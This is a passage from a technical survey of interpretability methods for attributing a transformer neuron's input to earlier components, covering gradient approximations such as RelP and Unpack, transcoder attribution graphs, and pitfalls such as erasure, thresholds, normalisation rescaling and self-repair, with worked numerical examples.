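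This method requires a separate backward pass for each component at each point. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that scoring all the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model this way takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Versions that need less compute move many activations together, or move the input embeddings, which changes the activations in turn. One set of backward passes then scores every component, but a component's score no longer equals the effect of patching it alone.

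### Freezing the nonlinear steps

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but change what it computes. RelP, short for relevance patching, treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant taken from the run:

| Step | Calculation | Treatment in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / s$ | Hold the scale $s$ fixed |
| Attention | $\sum_p \alpha_p o_p$ | Hold the attention weights $\alpha_p$ fixed |
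| GELU | $z \, \Phi(z)$ | Hold the factor $\Phi(z)$ fixed |
| Swish | $z \, \sigma(z)$ | Hold the factor $\sigma(z)$ fixed |
| Product in a gated neuron | $\mathrm{Swish}(g) \times u$ | Halve the gradient through each reading |

GELU multiplies its input by the probability $\Phi(z)$. For both functions, the frozen factor is the ratio of activation to pre-activation, as in the ratio rule above, not the slope.

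A gated neuron shows what difference these rules make. Suppose component P contributes 3 to the gate reading and 1 to the up reading, and Q contributes −1 and 2. The readings are then $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the frozen factor is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and the activation is $0.881 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.28$. RelP multiplies each contribution to the gate reading by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.881 \times 3 = 1.32$ and each contribution to the up reading by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.881 \times 2 = 0.88$. P therefore receives $3 \times 1.32 + 1 \times 0.88 = 4.84$:

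| Component | Gate contribution | Up contribution | Ordinary gradient score | RelP score | Fall in activation when removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 3 | 1 | 11.58 | 4.84 | 5.82 |
| Q | −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 2.43 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 11.83 | 5.28 | |

The ordinary scores add up to more than twice the activation. With the factor $\sigma(g)$ frozen, the neuron multiplies two linear readings of the stream, so doubling the stream would quadruple the neuron's output. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient-times-input scores for such a product always sum to exactly twice its value, so halving them restores the correct total. Without halving at each gated layer, the score of a route that crosses ten of them would be 1,024 times too large.

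Even when RelP's scores add up to the correct total, they can misstate individual effects. RelP gives Q a score of 0.44, but removing Q lowers the activation by 2.43. Freezing the factor also doesn't solve the problem of flat regions. For the GELU neuron whose pre-activation goes from −3 to 2, the frozen factor is 0.001, so RelP predicts a change of 0.01 instead of 1.96. The rule is exact when the replacement brings the pre-activation to zero, because the change in output then equals the change in input times the frozen ratio of output to input.

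On real models, the frozen rules did much better than ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored components in eight models on 100 pairs of sentences about names like Mary and John, and compared the scores with activation patching results. For feed-forward layers in GPT-2 large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. A few badly estimated components can greatly lower this kind of correlation, and ordinary gradients are known to do badly on GPT-2 small's first feed-forward layer, so 0.006 may exaggerate how poor attribution patching is elsewhere. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

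### Tracing neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual feed-forward neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be "have", not "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others. They counted a neuron separately at each position in a sentence.

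The near-complete result mentioned earlier for about 200 neurons is their faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that they restore when all other neurons are set to their average activations. When Arora and colleagues instead set the chosen neurons to their averages and left the others alone, the preference almost disappeared. Both tests use the original model, so the results don't depend on whether RelP's linear approximation is accurate.

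Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of a feed-forward layer's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted activations instead, using integrated gradients in both cases. They suggest that the difference arises because the nonlinear function acts on single neurons and not on the entries of the output vector. Results were similar in two Gemma-2 models.

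*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) used RelP on the same kind of sentence in Pythia-1B. The researchers treated its scores as hypotheses and tested the highest-scoring neurons by intervention. In the fully trained model, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. To find out which head a neuron acted through, they changed the neuron's activation, then repeated the change while holding fixed what one head collected from the neuron's position. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head.

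### Edges between neurons

A list of important neurons doesn't show which of them drive which others. Arora and colleagues score the connection from an earlier neuron to a later one by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's activation, using RelP's frozen rules. For two neurons at the same position in Llama, and ignoring routes through attention, this works out as

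$$E_{k \to t} = a_k \, \frac{\sigma(g)}{2s} \left( u \, (w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot v_k) + g \, (w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot v_k) \right)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the later neuron's readings. The two inner products are the virtual weights from neuron $k$, so the score combines them with the activity on this particular text.

The researchers can also let the gradient pass through the neurons in between to estimate the total effect, or block it at those layers. They call the blocked version the direct effect, but it still includes routes through attention heads with frozen patterns, so the term covers more here than it did earlier.

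To compare the versions, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, with up to 500,000 connections per text. They multiplied each connection's share of the later neuron's activation by that neuron's importance for the verb, and kept the connections with the largest products. Blocking the intermediate feed-forward layers worked best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. Total effects did worse, possibly because they count the same influence more than once. If one neuron affects another only through a third, a total-effect score adds a connection from the first neuron to the last, even though the two shorter connections already account for that influence.

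This is weaker evidence about connections than it may seem. The experiment removed a neuron when it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, and then measured the model's choice of verb. Connections do well on this test if they keep the right neurons in the circuit, but that doesn't show that changing the earlier neuron would change the later one by the amount the score predicts.

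In a separate experiment on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers grouped neurons by apparent role and scaled each group's activations up or down. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Scaling the sixth, which appeared to represent the general idea of a state, did not, even though its neurons had high scores.

### Passing credit backwards with Unpack

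Unpack, the method from *Every Component Is a Lookup*, uses no gradients. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the score of the answer and passes that credit backwards in shares:

1. For a feed-forward layer, it splits the credit among the layer's neurons according to how much each one's output contributed. It then splits each neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation.
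2. For an attention head, it splits the credit among the source tokens, and then among the earlier components that shaped the head's keys, queries and values.
3. It repeats this for every component that received credit until all of it reaches the embeddings or becomes negligible.

Values determine what a head copies from the positions it attends to. The full version gives keys, queries and values a third of the credit each by convention, like the half rule.

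To guard against the inflated shares that near-cancelling contributions produce, Unpack divides each contribution $r_i$ by

$$D = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big) \times \max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; 0.8 \sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

In the four-component example, the inner products 4, 4, −4 and 2 add up to 6, and their absolute values add up to 14. The guard makes the divisor 11.2 instead of 6, so A receives 36% of the credit instead of 67%. When we added a fifth component with an inner product of −5, A's share rose to 400% without the guard, but with the guard it is 26%. However, the guard also loses some of the credit. The shares in the four-component example add up to only 54%, and the loss can compound at each step.

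On ten test sentences, the guard was necessary, but its exact setting hardly affected the rankings. Without the guard, the correct name received more credit than the second mention of the wrong name in only half the sentences. With the setting changed from 0.8 to any other value of 0.2 or more, the correct name always received more. The method's percentages are less trustworthy than its rankings, because the correct name's average share rose from 22% to 42% as the setting increased from 0.2 to 2.

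On 100 sentences in GPT-2 small, the best version gave the correct name the most credit of any token 97% of the time, compared with at most 21% for versions that followed only the keys.

The recursion can also start from a component inside the model. Its developers used this to check three connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, including one in which certain heads change where the name-copying heads attend. In more than 95% of cases, the expected heads were among the 100 strongest sources. But the developers considered only heads after the first layer and only the type of route each connection was known to use. Without these restrictions, feed-forward layers and early heads get large scores simply because many routes pass through them. Someone studying a new neuron wouldn't know in advance which type of route to consider.

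### Learned features instead of neurons

A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using many features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads the stream, and a decoder vector, which writes to it. These correspond to a neuron's input and output directions. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, its contribution to a later feature with encoder vector $e_j$ is

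$$f_i \, (e_j \cdot d_i)$$

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents this split into a part that depends on the text and a fixed part that doesn't as the main advantage of transcoders for tracing circuits. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same formula in a model trained on biological data. The fixed part is a virtual weight, so it has the same interference problem as virtual weights between neurons.

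Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* extends the approach with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. The transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model, and attribution graphs then show how features contribute to one another and to the next word on a given text. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes the direct effect of every active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output scores. The graphs also include error nodes for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

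Each feature has a single input direction, even when the model's own neurons are gated, so there is no product to divide. However, an attribution graph divides up a feature's input, not a neuron's. A feature and a neuron may respond to the same texts for different reasons, so the graph is at best indirect evidence about the neuron. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the tools, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

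### What fixed attention patterns hide

RelP and attribution graphs both replace the model with one that is linear for the given text, which means holding the attention pattern fixed. They can therefore show what a head copied to the neuron's position, but not why it attended to the position it copied from.

In the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that some heads detect the repeated name and others use this to steer the name-copying heads away from it. A neuron that makes "Mary" more likely may get its input from a name-copying head. If the attention pattern is held fixed, all the credit that passes through this head goes to whatever wrote the vector at Mary's position. The heads that steered it there get no credit through this route, even though the head might have copied "John" without them.

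Routes through attention matter for most neurons. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far back in the text a neuron's input comes from. They sampled 128 neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated each one most, and used RelP to divide its activation among the tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained most neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, tokens further back, which can reach a neuron only through attention, received more of the credit. These figures also leave out whatever determined where the heads attended.

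Unpack follows keys and queries, so it can credit the steering heads. It outperforms the versions that follow only keys, which shows that the other routes carry useful information. But it wasn't tested against a version that follows only values, so the results don't show how much is lost by holding the attention pattern fixed.

### How the methods compare

Zhang and Wang measured how far gradient estimates were from activation patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope itself changes, and can apply it in several small steps. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

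| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | not run | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | not run | 48.7 |

The large errors on factual statements are surprising, because integrated gradients should approach the patching result as the number of points grows. Either ten points are far too few for those texts, or the two calculations differ in some other way. Either way, in studies of factual recall, these estimates are best used to choose what to patch.

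Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of a neuron's nonlinear function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole route to the output, and correcting for the neuron's curvature alone made the estimates worse. Gradients might therefore be more accurate when the outcome is a neuron partway through the model, because there are fewer nonlinear steps between the patched component and that neuron, but the study measured only effects on the output.

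RelP's advantage also depends on the size of the units. It clearly beat integrated gradients on single neurons, but only slightly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), where the units are whole layers and heads. For Llama 3.1 on MIB, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and ordinary edge attribution patching, compared with 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients.

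A newer method, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns the ranking of components instead of calculating it. Each training step keeps a random number of components, replaces the others with their values from a contrasting text, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. In September 2026 it led the MIB leaderboard with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit may favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a close match to the model's normal behaviour. On a measure that rewards small circuits, integrated gradients did about as well or slightly better for some kinds of unit.

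*Matryoshka Attribution* also compares the rankings. The weaker gradient methods largely agreed with it about attention heads but not about feed-forward layers, where its ranking was closer to those from direct interventions. So a claim that one feed-forward layer drives a later neuron is more likely to depend on the choice of method than the same claim about a head. Some disagreement is expected because gradients, ablation and the size of a layer's output measure different things, as *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) points out.

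## When is a large inner product not evidence of a cause?

A component can have a large inner product with a neuron's input direction and still make no difference to whether the neuron is active. A later layer may have removed what the component wrote, the component may add the same amount on every text, or another component may take over when it is missing. The neuron's threshold and the normalisation scale can also make a component's effect differ from its contribution. Conversely, a component with an inner product near zero can control the neuron through other parts of the model.

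Most experiments on these problems measured contributions to the next word's score, not to a neuron. The calculation is the same, because a word's score is the inner product of the normalised final stream with a fixed vector for that word. The mechanisms should therefore also apply to neurons, although the effects may differ in size.

### Erasure

Erasure happens when a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote, as C did to A in the four-component example. Both had large contributions, but removing A changed nothing because C then wrote nothing.

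Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in a four-layer model with GPT-2's design. They followed the output $c$ of one head in layer 0, the first layer, and measured how much of it the stream $x$ still contained at each later point:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, c) = \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

This projection ratio is 1 if the stream extends as far along $c$ as $c$ does, and 0 if it doesn't extend in that direction. On 300 samples of text, the median ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 91% of the first head's output.

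To test whether the six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors that the six heads copy, without changing where those heads attend. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the first head's output.

Feed-forward neurons in layers 0 and 1 of this model receive the head's output in full, so a large contribution to one of them is a real input. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 also receive the near-opposite of that output.

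That study covered one head in one small model, but a milder form of erasure is common in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, counting each attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as one. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers typically had a cosine between −0.15 and −0.3. For layers further apart, the cosine was mostly near zero or positive. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

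Both layers could be reacting to something earlier, so Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of the first layer's output the second one received, from none to double. The second layer's opposition to that output increased roughly in proportion. When it received none, the second layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the removed output, most strongly early in the model.

The second layer shrinks some parts of the first layer's output and amplifies others. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how strongly it responds to small changes along the 50 directions that carried the most of the first layer's output. Many of the responses were close to −1, which nearly cancels the change, and a smaller group was around 0.5, which increases it by about half. A later neuron that reads a direction with a response near −1 would receive almost nothing from the two layers together, while one that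 reads a direction with a response near 0.5 would receive about 1.5 times the first layer's direct contribution. However, the 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance in the first layer's output.

GPT-2 and Phi were the only two families without this pattern. Erasure could still occur in them, because the heads that Janiak and colleagues found erased output from two layers earlier, which a comparison of neighbouring layers would miss.

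To detect erasure, researchers can remove the component and record how each later component's contribution to the neuron changes. If the opposing contributions shrink, they were responses to the removed component. If they stay the same, a third component may have caused both the removed contribution and the opposing ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) does not count this case as erasure. Adding up the changes within each layer helps, because the erasure may be spread across several heads that each change only a little.

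### Contributions that never change

A component whose contribution never changes acts like part of the neuron's bias, so even a large contribution may not explain why the neuron is active on a particular text. In this example, component P always contributes 4, while component Q contributes 2 on the text in question and −1 on average:

| | This text | Average | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 4 | 4 | 0 |
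| Q | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Bias | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Pre-activation | 1 | −2 | 3 |

P contributes twice as much as Q, but Q accounts for the entire difference between this text and the average. P still matters, because the pre-activation would be −3 without it.

The last column generalises to any number of components. If $r_i$ is component $i$'s direct contribution on this text and $\bar{r}_i$ is its average contribution on a set of comparison texts, then

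$$z - \bar{z} = \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}_i)$$

The bias cancels. The equation is exact as long as one divides each contribution by its own text's normalisation scale before taking the average.

Janiak and colleagues constructed an extreme case using the head whose output later heads erase. They looked for words whose score vectors point in nearly the same direction as that head's output on most texts, and wrote a prompt for each of four such words. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model ranked "bottom" first and "top" second. Judging by inner products, the head supported "bottom". But its contribution hardly changed when the researchers gave it input from 300 unrelated texts instead, so the contribution was not a response to the prompt. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of four other heads that had contributed heavily to the four predictions.

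The researchers picked the words to produce this result. It shows that the mistake is possible, but not how often a large contribution is constant.

Subtracting an average requires choosing which texts to average over. Suppose a component contributes 4 on a question about the capital of France, 4 on average over questions about capitals, and 1 on average over ordinary text. Subtracting the first average leaves 0, and subtracting the second leaves 3. The first comparison concerns why the neuron is active for France and not for Spain, and the second concerns why it is active on questions about capitals at all. Both are reasonable questions, so a study should specify which comparison it made.

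The variance score in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* can't replace this comparison. A component with high variance may still be at its average on the text of interest, and then it doesn't explain the neuron's activation there.

### Thresholds

Two components each contribute 3 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −5, so the pre-activation and the activation are both 1. Removing either component alone lowers the pre-activation to −2 and the activation to 0. Each removal therefore reduces the activation by 1, and the two effects add up to 2, twice the original activation.

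The contributions alone do not reveal this, because what happens after a removal depends on the bias:

| Bias | Activation with both | Without one | Without both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| −5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three rows, each component contributes 3. With a bias of −2, the neuron stays active if one component is missing. With −5, it is active only when both are present. With −8, it is inactive even with both. GELU smooths these steps but barely changes the result. With a bias of −5, removing one component would lower a GELU neuron's activation from 0.84 to −0.05.

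Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* when they divided the output of feed-forward layers among the words of a text. They used integrated gradients, raising all the contributions together from zero to their actual values. For a neuron with one reading, this is the same as multiplying each contribution by the ratio of activation to pre-activation.

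In the example with a bias of −5, the result of integrated gradients depends on how one treats the bias. If the bias scales up from zero along with the two components, each component receives 3 and the bias receives −5. If it stays at −5 throughout, the neuron is inactive for the first five sixths of the path, and each component receives 0.5. Both divisions add up to 1. But removing either component lowers the activation by 1, and no division of an activation of 1 between two components can give each of them 1, so the problem isn't specific to integrated gradients.

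Thresholds also change which components matter when a neuron is inactive. Suppose one component contributes 10, another contributes −9, and the bias is −5, so the pre-activation is −4 and a ReLU neuron outputs zero. Removing the component that contributes 10 leaves the output at zero. Removing the one that contributes −9 raises the pre-activation to 5 and activates the neuron. A study that ranks only positive contributions would select the component that has no effect here and overlook the one that keeps the neuron inactive.

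One can detect these cases with simple arithmetic. At a fixed scale, removing a component makes an active ReLU neuron inactive if the component's contribution is at least as large as the neuron's pre-activation. For a group of components, the same comparison uses the sum of their contributions. This doesn't require running the model again, but it covers only direct effects, and there are too many groups to check all of them. The 64 layer-level components that feed the last block of Llama-7B form 2,016 pairs and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ groups of any size. For a gated neuron, one has to recalculate both readings and multiply them again.

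### Rescaling by normalisation

As in the four-component example, removing a component also changes the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for how this affects a word's score, and the same algebra applies to a neuron's pre-activation. If component $i$ contributes $r_i$, and removing its output changes the scale from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)(z - b) \; - \; \frac{s}{s'}\, r_i$$

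The first term rescales the neuron's whole reading, and the second subtracts the component's contribution. Even a small change in the scale can matter if the reading is much larger than the contribution. If the reading is 10, the component contributes 0.5, and the ratio $s/s'$ is 1.02, removing the component changes the pre-activation by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so rescaling offsets 38% of the 0.5 lost. With the same ratio, removing a component that contributes nothing could raise the pre-activation by 0.2.

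Rushing and Nanda found that removing a head usually shortens the stream. They examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct next word. Replacing its output with its output from another text lowered the scale on 91% of these tokens, and setting its output to zero lowered it on all of them. They suggest that components supporting the same prediction tend to write in the same direction, so removing one shortens their sum.

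Some researchers have removed this complication by training models to work without a varying scale. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the scale with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, training the model further between replacements. On a filtered set of texts, prediction error was only about 0.03 to 0.10 higher for the resulting models than for the best comparison model with LayerNorm.

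Baroni and colleagues used these models to measure the error in the usual fixed-scale calculation. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the fixed-scale estimate of its contribution to the correct word's score with its true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recalculating the scale. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the model without LayerNorm, it was zero, as the algebra requires. The average covers all heads, so it doesn't show how large the error is for the few with the largest contributions.

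Comparing the same models shows that some neurons act almost entirely through the scale. The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 medium contains "confidence neurons", which have long output vectors but change all words' scores by nearly the same amount. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of these neurons with their averages, prediction error increased in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. In the original, these neurons must therefore work by changing the stream's length. An earlier neuron could influence a later one in the same way even if their virtual weight is zero, although this experiment tested only the normalisation before the output.

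The scale also varies between positions in a text. In the original GPT-2 medium, the residual-stream vector at the first token is often almost ten times as long as those at other tokens, so raw inner products from the first position are not comparable with those from later positions.

For a direct effect, researchers can correct this by subtracting the component from the recorded stream and recalculating the scale, without a new run. Models without LayerNorm don't need this step, but they aren't the models researchers set out to explain. These models are overconfident in their predictions, and the largest one fails badly on a very small number of texts. Removing LayerNorm also didn't make attribution patching more accurate on sentences about names like Mary and John, so most of the method's error there probably comes from other nonlinear steps.

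### Routes that the inner product leaves out

A component can control a neuron without writing anything along its input direction. Consider a head that can copy a vector from one of two earlier positions. The vector at the first position would add 4 to the neuron's reading, and the vector at the second would add nothing. Component E writes a vector perpendicular to the neuron's input direction, but the head uses this vector to decide where to attend:

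| | Attention to first position | Head's contribution | E's contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With E | 90% | 3.6 | 0 |
| Without E | 10% | 0.4 | 0 |

Ignoring normalisation, removing E lowers the neuron's reading by 3.2, although E's direct contribution is zero.

Early layers often have large indirect effects. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they calculated its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred word. They also measured how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct because few layers come after them. This is consistent with early layers mainly preparing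 information for later ones. The experiment doesn't separate early layers' influence on where heads attend from their influence on what heads copy or on feed-forward layers in between.

Researchers can separate these routes for a particular neuron by measuring the component's total effect, then repeating the replacement with all attention weights held at their original values. In the example, the second replacement has no effect, so E must act by changing where the head attends. When an effect does remain, researchers can also hold the intermediate feed-forward layers fixed. The effects through the separate routes may not add up exactly to the total, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the vectors it copies, and a component can change both.

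The weight-patching method of Sun and colleagues also covers part of this influence. For each head, it copies the query and output weights, so it tests changes in both the head's queries and its output. It leaves out the key weights, which also affect where the head attends, because several heads may share them.

### Compensation after an ablation

Removing a component can have little effect because of erasure or because a backup takes over. McGrath and colleagues compare the two in a small model. The value $y$ is the sum of what one component writes, $x$, and what a later component adds in response:

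$$y = x + f(x)$$

Suppose the first component's contribution $x$ is normally 3. In erasure, $f(x) = -x$, so the total $x + f(x)$ is 0 whether or not the first component is removed. In self-repair, $f(x)$ is 0 when $x$ is 3 and 3 otherwise, so the total is 3 with or without the first component.

Removing $x$ changes nothing in either case, but the original runs differ. With erasure, the run already contains two opposite contributions. With self-repair, the first component supplies the entire reading and the backup adds nothing, so the backup isn't visible until someone removes the first component.

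In real models, later layers can compensate in two ways when an earlier layer's output is replaced. In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the model's preferred word. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers had been lowering that word's score, and they lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, they together made up for about 70% of the loss. Their relative sizes changed with depth, and for attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from feed-forward layers.

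Earlier researchers suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since this model was trained without it.

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda tested single heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families.

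The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely. The same head could be almost fully compensated for on one token and not at all on another, and sometimes removing a head that had been raising the score made the score rise. For a few heads with substantial contributions, the size of the contribution was hardly related to the effect of removing the head. An average over many texts would hide these differences.

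In many layers, rescaling by normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit extreme values before averaging. Feed-forward neurons that had been erasing the head's output also contributed to the repair by erasing less of it. In Llama-7B, they looked at tokens on which one late head contributed a lot. On over 40% of them, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution.

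The repairing neurons changed from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Testing a fixed list of suspected backup neurons could therefore miss many of those that respond.

Removing the head changes the activations of these erasing neurons, so the head does affect them. But their response partly hides the head's effect on the model's answer. An experiment meant to find what drives these neurons could therefore make the head look unimportant if it measured only the answer.

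When a component contributes a lot but has a small total effect, researchers can next compare every later component's contribution to the neuron before and after the ablation. Components whose contributions rose may be backups, which researchers can then ablate together with the original component. Rushing and Nanda also recommend holding the normalisation scale fixed, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation. In one case, setting a head's output to zero raised the correct word's score even though the head had contributed positively. No attention or feed-forward layer came after this head, so rescaling alone must have caused the rise.

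These precautions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Removing several components takes the model further from its normal states, and holding the later layers fixed measures only the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, measured compensation only in the model's output scores, so their results don't show how often other components restore a particular neuron's pre-activation after an ablation.

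### Scores that depend on one another

Scores from a single run can't predict what happens when several components are missing, partly because of compensation and partly because removing one component can change the scores of the rest. In the threshold example with a bias of −5, both components have a gradient score of 3. Removing one makes the neuron inactive, so its slope is zero. The other component's score then drops to zero, even though its inner product with the input direction hasn't changed.

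Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, met this problem while trying to make models cheaper to run. They score each neuron by its activation $a_i$ times the gradient of the output $F$, the log probability of the next token, and switch off the neurons with the lowest scores. In Phi-2, switching off neurons in earlier layers changed the scores in later layers, more so for feed-forward neurons than for attention heads. Recalculating all scores after every change would be slow, so they add a correction based on a bound they derived for the error:

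$$S_i = a_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} + \frac{1}{2}\, |a_i| \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the neurons in the same layer. The next table gives the quality of the answers to a set of questions when only half of the neurons and heads remain active, measured by BLEU, which scores how closely a text matches a reference text:

| Ranking | Phi-2 | Llama-3-8B |
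|---|---:|---:|
| Size of activation | 25.3 | 13.6 |
| Activation times gradient | 22.5 | 4.2 |
| With the correction | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Full model | 33.9 | 26.5 |

The correction clearly helps, but the results don't show that it works by capturing the dependence between neurons. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so within a layer the correction just favours neurons with large activations. Combining activation size with the gradient score may be useful for other reasons. For attributing a single neuron's input, it is safer to recalculate the scores after each removal, which is practical when only a few components are being studied.

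### Where the inner product is right

Despite these problems, the direct contributions are exact for the run they were calculated from. Unlike the result of an ablation, they don't depend on a choice of replacement value.

In the self-repair example, the inner product describes what happened better than the ablation does. The first component supplied the neuron's entire input and the backup supplied nothing, yet someone who relied only on the ablation would conclude that the first component was irrelevant. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility in such a case lies with the component that acted or with those that respond when it is removed. The component that acted explains the original run, but the others also matter for predicting what the model would do without it.

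A disagreement between the two measures is also useful in itself. A large contribution with a small total effect suggests erasure, compensation or rescaling, while a small contribution with a large total effect suggests an indirect route. The following tests can tell these and the other cases apart:

| Problem | Test that detects it |
|---|---|
| Erasure | Remove the component and check whether opposing contributions from later components shrink |
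| Constant contribution | Subtract the component's average contribution on comparison texts |
| Threshold | Subtract contributions singly and in groups, then apply the neuron's nonlinear function |
| Rescaling by normalisation | Recalculate the scale without the component's output |
| Missing route | Measure the total effect, then repeat with attention weights or intermediate layers held fixed |
| Compensation | Compare later components' contributions before and after the ablation, then remove likely backups too |
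| Interdependent scores | Recalculate the remaining scores after each removal |
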